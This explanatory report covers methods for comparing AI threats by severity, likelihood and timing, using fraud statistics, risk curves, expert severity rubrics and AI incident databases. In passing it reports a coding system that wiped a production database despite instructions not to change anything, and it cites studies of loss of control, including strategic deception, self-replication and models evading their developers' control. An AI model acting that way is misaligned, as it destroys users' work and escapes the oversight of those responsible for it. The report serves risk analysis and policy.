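# Comparing AI threats by severity and timing: data, methods and the gap in the research

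## What comparing AI threats by severity and timing means

Comparing AI threats by severity and timing means estimating how much harm each could do, how likely that harm is and when it could come, then comparing the results. Governments, AI companies and researchers need such comparisons because they have limited money and staff, and the dangers people attribute to AI range from forged voices in phone calls to systems that nobody can switch off. Many of the tools come from older fields such as nuclear engineering, where analysts had to quantify the risk of accidents that had never happened.

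Two threats from opposite ends of that range show why the comparison is hard. Criminals already use AI to write persuasive messages, clone voices and make fake videos of celebrities recommending investments. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which tallies cybercrime complaints to the bureau, lists 22,364 complaints that mention AI. Those complaints involved losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 each, out of $20.877 billion for all cybercrime.

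The $893 million could be too low or too high. Investment scams with a reported link to AI cost victims $632 million, against more than $8 billion for all investment scams. The FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, though some of the gap is presumably ordinary fraud. The figure could also be too high, because some of these criminals would have taken the money without AI. The harm that would occur without AI is the *baseline*, and a fair estimate of AI's effect counts only the increase over it, the *uplift*.

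There is no such tally for loss of control over an advanced AI system, which could cause irreversible harm. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. It grades 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to that point, including strategic deception and self-replication, and concludes that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". This is a grade of the evidence, not a probability, and the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) describes current capabilities as insufficient for loss of control, but finds growing evidence of abilities that could contribute to it. According to Computer Weekly,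 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found too little evidence to determine when or how loss of control might happen.

Only one of the two threats has a dollar figure, while the other is described with an adjective. Comparing them would require an estimate of the probability that each will cause a stated amount of harm within a stated period.

### The basic terms

A *threat* is a distinct way AI could cause harm. Its *severity* is how much harm results if it happens, measured in deaths, money or another stated unit. Putting deaths, dollars and lost liberties on one scale is a separate problem. *Likelihood* is the probability that harm of a stated size occurs within a stated period. The *horizon* is the period over which harm counts. "A 10% chance of catastrophe" means very little unless the speaker defines catastrophe and gives a date by which it would occur.

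*Onset* is the date from which a threat can cause harm of a stated size, so one threat can have different onsets for different sizes of harm. By the FBI's figures, AI-assisted fraud has passed its onset for losses of $500 million a year. The same figures contain no evidence that it has passed its onset for $50 billion a year, which is more than twice the losses from all the cybercrime they cover.

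The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that an event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. If the rate is a constant h, the chance of the event within T years is

1 − (1 − h)^T

A hazard rate of 2% a year therefore gives a 9.6% chance over five years and a 33% chance over twenty.

Estimating the chance that an event will happen works for loss of control, which one can picture as a single event, but it works badly for fraud. The FBI received a complaint mentioning AI about once every 24 minutes in 2025, so the chance of at least one more next year is practically 100%, which isn't useful to know. The yearly total is the uncertain part. Both threats can be compared by estimating the chance that the harm from each in a given year reaches a given size.

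*Expected harm* is each possible amount of harm multiplied by its probability, then summed:

expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

where x is an amount of harm and p its probability. With probabilities per year and harm in money, the result is a sum of money per year, and engineers often treat that sum as the risk itself, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains before turning to a more general definition.

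### Risk as scenarios, probabilities and consequences

The general definition comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, an article by two risk analysts that draws many of its examples from nuclear power. A risk analysis, they argue, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage. The risk is the whole set:

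R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

To plot the scenarios, the analyst sorts them by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The running total at each size x is the chance of damage of x or more. The plotted totals form a staircase that falls from left to right, and a smooth line through the steps is the *risk curve*.

Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence", because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever the products match. Some invented numbers make the objection concrete. Suppose threat A has, in a given year, a 50% chance of costing $1 billion, a 5% chance of costing $10 billion and a 0.5% chance of costing $100 billion. Threat B has a 0.15% chance of costing $1 trillion and otherwise costs nothing. The expected harm of each is $1.5 billion a year. The curves look nothing alike:

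| Harm in the year | Threat A: chance of at least this much | Threat B: chance of at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 55.5% | 0.15% |
| $10 billion | 5.5% | 0.15% |
| $100 billion | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| $1 trillion | 0% | 0.15% |

The curves cross somewhere above $100 billion. When curves cross, Kaplan and Garrick point out, nobody can readily call one risk bigger than the other. An analyst can force an answer by weighting each size of loss and averaging, but this loses a lot of information. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, similarly argues that an average may suit a decision-maker who cares about average losses but not one who fears extreme losses. A government that could absorb $100 billion in losses but not $1 trillion has good reason to worry more about threat B.

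Kaplan and Garrick use a family of curves to show how far the curve can be trusted. They imagine running the same course of action many times and counting how often damage of each size occurs. Nobody knows what those counts would be, so the analyst draws several curves, each with a degree of confidence attached. An analyst who reads the frequency of a given level of damage off the 90% curve can be 90% confident that the true frequency is no higher. The curves would lie close together for a threat with decades of records, but very far apart for loss of control.

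### Three meanings of "timing"

People who say that one threat is "sooner" or "more urgent" than another may have any of three things in mind.

One meaning of timing is onset, or when a threat begins. The onset of AI fraud is already on record, at least for modest sums, but the onset of loss of control has to be forecast, and some versions of it have no clearly defined starting event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. If people hand over decisions to AI systems a few at a time, there may be no single day on which control was lost, so the analyst has to choose an amount of harm and date the onset from when it is reached.

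Another is how the yearly chance changes after onset. It can climb as more people get hold of a capability, or fall as defences improve. With a different hazard rate h₁, h₂, … for each year, the chance of the event within T years becomes

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

and the choice of horizon can then decide which threat comes out on top. Take a threat with a hazard rate of 5% every year from now on, and a second with none for three years and 10% a year from then on. Over five years the chances are 23% and 19%. Over ten years they are 40% and 52%. The order has flipped, though neither threat has changed. Estimates also go out of date as knowledge improves, which is why Paté-Cornell treats a long-term risk analysis as something to keep revising.

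Timing can also mean how long preparation takes. Suppose two threats are each six years away. If a defence against the first takes one year to build and a defence against the second takes five, work on the first must start within five years and work on the second within one. The longer a defence takes to build, the riskier it is to wait for proof. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Banks can learn from this year's frauds and do better next year, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) stresses that an irreversible catastrophe allows no second attempt. Whatever preparation it needs must therefore be finished before onset.

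"Timing" has a different meaning in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI Risk Repository*. They coded the timing of each risk as before the deployment of an AI system (13%), after it (62%) or other (25%). These codes mark a stage in the life of a product, which is useful for deciding where to put a safeguard. But a voice-cloning scam from last year and a takeover by a system that nobody has yet built can both be coded "post-deployment", so counting the codes can't show when a risk will occur.

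### Drawing up the list of threats

The Repository is nonetheless the natural place to start a list. Slattery and colleagues searched the literature for frameworks that classify AI risks. They screened 7,945 of 17,288 records, read 91 documents in full and kept 43, then added another 31 that experts recommended. They extracted 1,725 risks from these 74 documents and modified an existing classification to fit them. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains, in which they could place 87% of the risks.

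Many of the 1,725 entries describe the same threat in different words. Some entries also use a single term for different threats. For example, "privacy" may refer to a chatbot that leaks its training data or to government surveillance. The number of entries on a subject does not show how dangerous it is. The average framework covered only eight of the 24 subdomains, and 7% of frameworks mentioned harms from AI systems interacting with one another. That low percentage may only mean that few authors had thought about these harms yet. Slattery and colleagues note that the Repository does not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks.

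The subdomains also overlap. AI-assisted fraud fits fairly well into one, "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", but loss of control touches at least two: "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". The clearest overlap is between dangerous capabilities and the subdomain for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts who rated the Repository's subdomains. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI as a tool for attack, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what a system is able to do, whether through misuse, goals that conflict with human ones, or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon plausibly belongs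 in both.

Overlap between categories hardly matters in a catalogue, but it matters a great deal once the threats are given numbers. If an analyst puts the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack at 4% and counts it under two headings, a sum across the list includes it twice, and both headings move up the ranking because of one scenario. Kaplan and Garrick required categories of scenarios to be mutually exclusive for this reason. The breadth of a category also distorts the ranking. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both states with autonomous weapons programmes and lone individuals with off-the-shelf tools. If that category were split into five narrower threats, each would probably rank lower, even though the underlying risks would be the same.

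Some subdomains are causes of harm rather than harms themselves. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers, does damage mainly by making unsafe releases more likely, and that damage falls under other headings. A clearer list would start from events. Chin separates the hazard, the event and the consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. If each threat on the list is an event, then races, capabilities and poor oversight become causes that raise its probability, and each death or dollar of damage is counted only once.

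No list of scenarios will be complete. Kaplan and Garrick answered this objection by adding a category, "other", for the scenarios nobody has thought of, and giving it a probability like the rest. There is some evidence for estimating that probability, because none of these scenarios has happened yet, and any that had would be on the list. That evidence is weak for a technology that changes every few months, so the "other" category should probably be given a large probability.

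### The ideal output, and who would use it

Put together, these pieces describe what a full answer would look like. For each threat k and each coming year t, it would give

P(harm from threat k in year t ≥ x)

for every size of harm x. That is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, drawn afresh for each year, with a band around it for uncertainty. Deaths and money would have separate curves unless the analyst has a defensible way of converting one into the other. The analyst would also state the assumed scenario, for instance *business as usual*, in which no further AI-specific safeguards are added, and would attach to each threat the time that preparation takes.

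For fraud, the curve for next year would start near 100% at a few hundred million dollars, drop steeply somewhere in the billions, and have a fairly narrow band. For loss of control, it might lie close to zero next year and rise later, with a long flat stretch out to extreme harm and a band so wide that its top and bottom edges would justify different policies. Even that curve would be useful, because it would show how much of a disagreement about priorities comes from the estimates and how much from attitudes to rare disasters. The curves would still not show how the threats depend on each other. A single advance in AI could bring forward the onset of several threats at once, and Paté-Cornell warns that analysts who treat linked failures as independent can badly underestimate the total.

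The people who divide up budgets would use this comparison. According to Saeri and colleagues' summary of the two main guides, the US standards agency NIST tells organisations in its AI Risk Management Framework to triage because resources are finite and risks differ in severity, while the international standard ISO 31000 advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then spending in proportion to expected harm. ISO's rule needs only one number per threat, so it would rank the invented threats A and B equally. A cautious regulator who had the whole curve could depart from the rule and explain why.

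Uuk and colleagues write that regulators, including the EU AI Office and national safety institutes, must also divide scarce attention between threats. They advise regulators not to dismiss loss of control or take resources away from risks with stronger evidence. They add that loss of control may look less well evidenced than simpler risks such as fraud, even when the danger is comparable, so ranking threats by strength of evidence would favour the simpler risks.

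A ranking alone would not determine which threats to spend money on first. Kaplan and Garrick insist that a risk makes sense only when considered alongside the costs and benefits of the available options. A ministry that could prevent a tenth of all AI-assisted fraud for $5 million might sensibly do that first, even if it ranked loss of control as the top threat.

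## Measuring unlike harms on one scale

To rank AI-assisted fraud against loss of control, an analyst needs a unit that suits both. Fraud mostly takes people's money, while an AI system outside human control could kill people, destroy infrastructure or bring down a government. The analyst can count each kind of harm in its own unit, convert everything to money, or sort harms into levels such as "minor" and "severe". Each method leaves something out, and switching methods can change which threat looks worse.

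### Natural units and money

The simplest option is to measure each harm in the unit people already use for it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) counts cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties. Such figures are the easiest to check against records, and nobody has to decide what a life is worth.

Threats are harder to rank when they do more than one kind of damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-assisted attacks on hospitals kill 300 people and cost $5 billion a year, while attacks on power grids kill 40 people and cost $1 billion. The hospital attacks are worse on both counts, so there is no need to convert lives into dollars. But if the grid attacks cost $9 billion, the hospital attacks kill 260 more people while the grid attacks cost $4 billion more. The ranking then depends on whether a life is valued at more or less than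 about $15.4 million.

Economists convert deaths into money using the *value of a statistical life*, which they work out from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government departments use values somewhat above $10 million. The grid attacks are worse at $13 million a life, but the hospital attacks are worse at $20 million. Anterola and colleagues call this kind of conversion "contestable" and measure harm from biological weapons in casualties instead.

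Measuring harm in money leaves a lot out, even before anyone has to put a dollar value on a death. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate covers direct losses, response costs and spending on defence, but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. A dollar total also gives every dollar the same weight, though a $40,000 loss can ruin a pensioner and barely affect a bank.

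### The rubric in the Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues asked experts about 24 risks, many of which mainly harm privacy, equality or politics, so measuring only deaths and dollars would not have been enough. Their Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds with feedback between them, used a *rubric*, a table that describes each level of severity for each kind of harm. They adapted it from the AI Harm Framework and a set of severity scales that Simon Mylius published in 2024. Hoffmann and Frase wrote the framework in 2023 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It separates tangible harms, such as injury and lost money, from intangible ones, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

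The rubric has five levels and ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. Four of the ten look like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
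| 2 Minor | Injuries, some severe, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
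| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state |

For each risk, the experts spread 100 points across the five levels according to how likely they thought each level was over five years. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they had to use the level of the most severe one, according to the results dashboard of MIT FutureTech, a research group involved in the study. A threat that is catastrophic in one area therefore scores the same as one that is catastrophic in all ten.

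Putting unlike harms on the same level also amounts to calling them equally bad. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match. They suggest, for example, that authoritarian lock-in, a tyranny that nobody can dislodge, might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. A lower level, "severe", oddly includes both the $893 million that Americans reported losing in AI-related cybercrime in 2025 and an authoritarian takeover.

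The rubric's financial column has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. In the draft, "catastrophic" losses began at $10 billion, but six experts who tried out the survey while thinking aloud considered that figure too low. Estimates of current damage already exceed $10 billion a year for some risks, and research on global catastrophes tends to start at $100 billion or more. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left "severe" ending at $10 billion. They decided against adding a sixth level because the extra effort for experts would outweigh the gain in precision. An expert who expects a $50 billion loss therefore has to round it up or down, and only rounding up adds to the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks across the 10% line that they use in their headline findings.

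The rubric has no column for harm to animals or to AI systems. Experts who rated "AI welfare", the risk of mistreating AI systems that might be sentient, had to adapt the column on human rights, and many found this hard. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and caution against reading its low scores as a judgement that it is unimportant.

Some experts were also unsure whether to count all the harm a system does or only the increase over the baseline. One gave the example of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and the expert imagined dozens to hundreds of deaths a year as a result. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance doesn't cover, some of them would have died anyway. Experts could therefore rate the same harm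 "severe" if they count every death but "substantial" if they count only the extra deaths.

### What "catastrophic" means in different sources

Several laws and studies define "catastrophic", with thresholds that differ by a factor of millions. The lowest threshold is in SB 53, California's 2025 law on developers of the most advanced AI models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission by the Australian charity Good Ancestors, gives the definition from the charity's "stress test", a survey of experts about Australia's readiness for AI threats. The highest threshold is from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats to humanity. According to Saeri and colleagues, its definition required 800 million deaths, about a tenth of the world's population.

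| Source | Deaths | Money | Money threshold ÷ deaths threshold | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50, counting serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage | $20 million | A single incident of a listed kind |
| Australian stress test | More than 1,000 (or 2,000 casualties) | More than A$20 billion | A$20 million | Harm in Australia |
| Delphi study | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | $100,000 | Or the top level in any of eight other areas |
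| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | About 800 million | None | None | None |

Dividing the money threshold by the deaths threshold gives the price of a life at which the two are equally bad. For SB 53 and the Australian test, that price is in the range governments use, but for the Delphi study it is about a hundredth of that. A threat can therefore count as catastrophic under the study's rubric far more easily through financial losses than through deaths. At $10 million a life, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, but the rubric classes the loss as "catastrophic" and the deaths as "severe".

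The University of Queensland (2026) described the study's catastrophes as over a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or the worldwide collapse of democracy and civil rights. Because any one of these is enough, a 10% chance of catastrophe could consist almost entirely of costly outcomes in which few people die, which readers of the headline results can easily miss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have concentrated on one area, such as financial loss, because it was easier to quantify.

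SB 53 also limits which events count. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Thousands of small frauds by human criminals would not qualify, however large the total, so Anterola and colleagues use the law's $1 billion only as a rough reference point for yearly cyber losses. They report that New York's RAISE Act has the same thresholds. The victim threshold changed while California's bill was in the legislature, from more than 100 people in one California State Assembly analysis to more than 50 in a later one.

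Probabilities of a "catastrophic" event can't be compared across these definitions. An analyst might believe that, over the next five years, AI has a 20% chance of killing more than 50 people in one incident, an 8% chance of killing more than 1,000, a 1% chance of killing more than 1 million and a 0.02% chance of killing 800 million. This analyst's probability of a catastrophe would be 20%, 8%, 1% or 0.02%, depending on whose definition the question used.

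Saeri and colleagues cite tournament forecasts of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, whereas their own experts gave most risks more than 10%. They point to their more lenient definition as a reason, but it may explain only part of the gap. To separate real disagreement from a difference in wording, both groups would have to give probabilities for the same list of thresholds.

### Averaging the levels

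Levels cause a further problem when analysts do arithmetic with them. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart on the results dashboard, places each risk by its "expected severity". To calculate it, the researchers number the levels from 1 to 5, multiply each number by its probability and add the results. Their example is a risk with a 20% chance of being negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic:

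0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

This only makes sense if each step up the scale adds the same amount of harm, so that going from "severe" to "catastrophic" adds as much as going from "negligible" to "minor". But the steps in the rubric get much bigger. The upper limits for financial loss at the first four levels are $10,000, $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion, each a hundred times the one before.

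Compare a threat that is certain to be "substantial" with one that has an even chance of being "negligible" or "catastrophic". Take "substantial" to mean 50 deaths, "catastrophic" to mean 1 million and "negligible" to mean none:

| Measure | Certain to be "substantial" | Half "negligible", half "catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|
| Average level | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of "substantial" or worse | 100% | 50% |
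| Expected deaths | 50 | 500,000 |

Both threats have the same average level, but their expected deaths differ 10,000-fold. The chart's other axis, the chance of "substantial" or worse, even makes the far deadlier threat look smaller.

The dashboard's example has the same fault. If "severe" means 10,000 deaths, "minor" means none, and the other values stay the same, the 5% chance of catastrophe accounts for 97% of expected deaths but only a tenth of the score of 2.55. In the study's actual results, "dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" tie with an average of 3.49, although the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and competitive dynamics 16.6%.

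Severity levels are still useful. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, for novel risks with little or no historical data, because precise probabilities require the kind of loss records that insurers have. An analyst can calculate with the lower and upper limits of each band instead of averaging the level numbers. If the dashboard's example described deaths alone, the expected total would be between about 50,000 and about 400 million. The upper figure is so high because the top level has no limit short of everyone on Earth. Most of the range comes from not knowing how bad a "catastrophic" outcome would be, so splitting the top level at 100 million deaths would narrow it more than refining any lower level.

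### Persistence and reversibility

Harms of the same size can also differ in how long they last and whether anyone can stop them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, include this in a taxonomy of loss of control. They define severity as how many people an event affects and how badly, and *persistence* as how hard the harm is to interrupt. Interrupting it means stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting the process it has already set off. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

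Persistence in this sense differs from irreversibility. Operators might shut down a malfunctioning system within an hour, but they could not reverse the deaths it had caused.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of economic damage. They plotted those 12 and divided the chart into three classes:

- *Deviation* covers events that do limited harm and are easy to contain. The upper limit is $1.4 billion, which is an inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of national-level risks. None of the 12 scenarios falls here, but recent real incidents do, such as a coding system that wiped a production database after instructions not to change anything.
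- *Bounded loss of control* covers events that do great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight scenarios fall here.
- *Strict loss of control* covers the most severe and permanent events, above all human extinction. Four scenarios fall here.

The position of each scenario comes from its estimated cost:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points to a scenario's score. The cheapest scenario, at $30 billion, scores 71, and extinction, at $550 trillion, scores 100. The two look fairly close on the chart, although extinction costs about 18,000 times as much. The $550 trillion is a strange price for extinction, since it comes to less than $70,000 for each person alive.

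A bigger problem for comparing threats is that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so all 12 points lie on a diagonal line. They did this because longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more. They consider the two measures close to equivalent for these scenarios, but invite others to try alternatives such as effects on health or wellbeing. A separate measure of persistence is most useful when a threat's cost is a poor guide to how long it lasts. Automated trading might cause a crash that costs $1 trillion and is over within a year. A regime that uses AI surveillance to stay in power might do less economic damage but last for generations. If the same dollar figure measured both severity and persistence, the crash would rank as more persistent than the regime.

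An analyst could instead estimate the harm per year and the number of years, and report both. The choice of horizon still matters, because a harm of $1 billion a year that lasts 50 years adds up to $50 billion, but a study with a five-year horizon would count at most $5 billion of it. The wording of some columns in the Delphi rubric reflects how lasting a harm is. The environmental levels run from reversible damage to irreversible loss of habitat and beyond, and the word "lock-in" suggests a permanence that "takeover" does not. The financial column has no such distinction, so a loss that an economy recovers from in two years counts the same as one it never recovers from.

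### Can anyone price rights and democracy?

Many people would object to putting a price on rights and democracy because they believe these have none. Free elections aren't sold in a market, and someone who would refuse any sum for their vote isn't miscalculating. Prices based on what people are willing to pay also give more weight to the rich, who can pay more. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty when they ask how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression. The rubric puts voter suppression on the same level as 1 to 99 casualties, which few people would defend as an exact equivalence.

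The standard reply is that any ranking involves a trade-off. Suppose a ministry spends $10 million on protecting an election when the same money would have saved five lives by securing hospital computers. It has implicitly treated the protection as worth at least five lives. Trying to avoid the trade-off by ranking every threat to democracy above every other kind of threat would put a one-in-a-billion chance of a rigged election above a near-certain epidemic, which hardly anyone would accept.

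The reply succeeds against people who want a ranking without trade-offs. It doesn't show that the trade-offs are good, since the ministry may have followed habit or lobbying and may value an election differently next year. It also doesn't prove that analysts need a single value for democracy. Suppose one threat would kill 200 people, and another would kill 20 and corrupt a national election. The second threat is worse if an honest election is worth more than 180 lives. People who value it at 1,000 lives and at 100,000 lives will agree on the order, and only those whose valuations are near 180 need to be more precise. An analyst can publish that break-even figure and leave the valuation to elected officials.

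Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study to build agreement on the levels of severity, which could remove the oddest pairings from the rubric. The levels would still reflect the panelists' values, and AI experts have no special authority on how much an honest election is worth.

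## What records of past incidents show

Once analysts have chosen a unit of harm, they can start looking for numbers in records of the harm AI has already done. Aviation and medicine have authorities that collect accident reports, but records of AI incidents come mostly from the news. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require some companies to report serious incidents, but Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that neither law requires anyone to publish the reports.

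### How an event becomes a record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers, who send in news articles, legal filings and other reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. Human editors decide what to include and group reports of the same incident. By mid-2026 the AIID had 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they come across, so the database partly reflects what a fairly small group of people read. It also depends on where the editors look. They added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, some of them older events found through searches of Balkan and other southeastern European news, according to a roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026).

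The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which is almost fully automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of the day's events concern AI. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label among its articles.

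More than a third of AIM's records are hazards, so a count of its records includes many things that have not happened. A record from 1 December 2026, for example, concerns warnings that advanced AI could cause a global collapse in asset values. AIM also tends to count the same event repeatedly, because an article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to start a new record. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching records for 2025, but only three separate cases after removing duplicates and general stories about the problem.

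Many other events never reach a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it, and then the report has to reach the database and fit its definition. As an illustration, if half the events that reached each of these six steps passed it, fewer than 2% would get in. The share that goes unrecorded also differs between threats. A fatal crash involving a driverless car in the United States is very likely to be on record. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, which its owner may replace before anyone has identified the pattern.

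### The MIT Tracker's severity ratings

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AIID and rates their severity. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, a language model reads the reports and gives each incident a level from "negligible" to "catastrophic" for each of 13 kinds of harm. Ten of the 13 match the areas in the Delphi study's rubric. The others are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the Tracker covered 1,600 incidents in November 2026.

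Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the Tracker's data as of 10 June 2026, when it had 1,498 incidents:

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
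| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

The Tracker rates individual incidents, so it leaves out harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses spread over a whole economy. Its ratings therefore don't show that socioeconomic harm is a small problem.

Most of the severity ratings are low. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have the second-lowest rating on a scale from 0 to 5, and only ten have the highest. A "negligible" rating can also mean that the reports don't mention that kind of harm, though it may still have occurred.

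Giudici and colleagues calculate a version of the Gini index, a measure of concentration best known from studies of income inequality, for each kind of harm. They suggest that categories with high values may deserve a closer look, but caution that a high value does not by itself indicate greater severity. The index is high whenever incidents are concentrated at one severity level, even the lowest. Environmental harm has the highest value, 0.461, because almost every incident did negligible environmental harm. If every incident had the same rating, the index would be 0.462. Environmental harm ranks last on their separate measure of severity.

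The ratings are also hard to check. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human reviewers independently rated ten incidents on the ten original kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The reviewers then settled their differences, and the researchers compared eight language models' ratings with the settled ones. Several models agreed with the settled ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but the reviewers' own agreement was low.

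Rating errors most distort the count of rare, severe incidents. If the model wrongly gave the top rating to 1% of the 1,166 incidents with low financial harm, it would add about 12 false top ratings, more than the ten top ratings in the data. Anyone using the top ratings should read those ten cases individually, which would not take long.

### Why a rising count is not a rate

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international organisation based in Beijing, gives the number of records in the OECD's monitor:

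| Period | Records of incidents and hazards | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 2,700 | 225 |
| 2025 | About 4,600 | 383 |
| January to August 2026 | More than 4,600 | More than 575 |

The monthly average more than doubled in under two years. Some of the increase could come from the monitor's switch from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024. The OECD has been reclassifying its earlier records to make them consistent. Journalists also write far more about AI than they used to. The OECD notes that incidents have grown in number but fallen as a share of all AI news, which is consistent with either more harm from AI or more attention from reporters. The World Internet Conference itself warns that growth in records does not necessarily mean growth in actual incidents.

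Three quantities determine the number of records:

records = amount of use × harmful events per use × chance that an event is on record

From 2024 to 2025, the number of records grew by a factor of 1.7. Assuming the chance of recording an event stayed the same, harm per use fell by 15% if use doubled, but rose by 70% if use stayed flat. Without a measure of use, we cannot tell from the count whether harm per use rose or fell.

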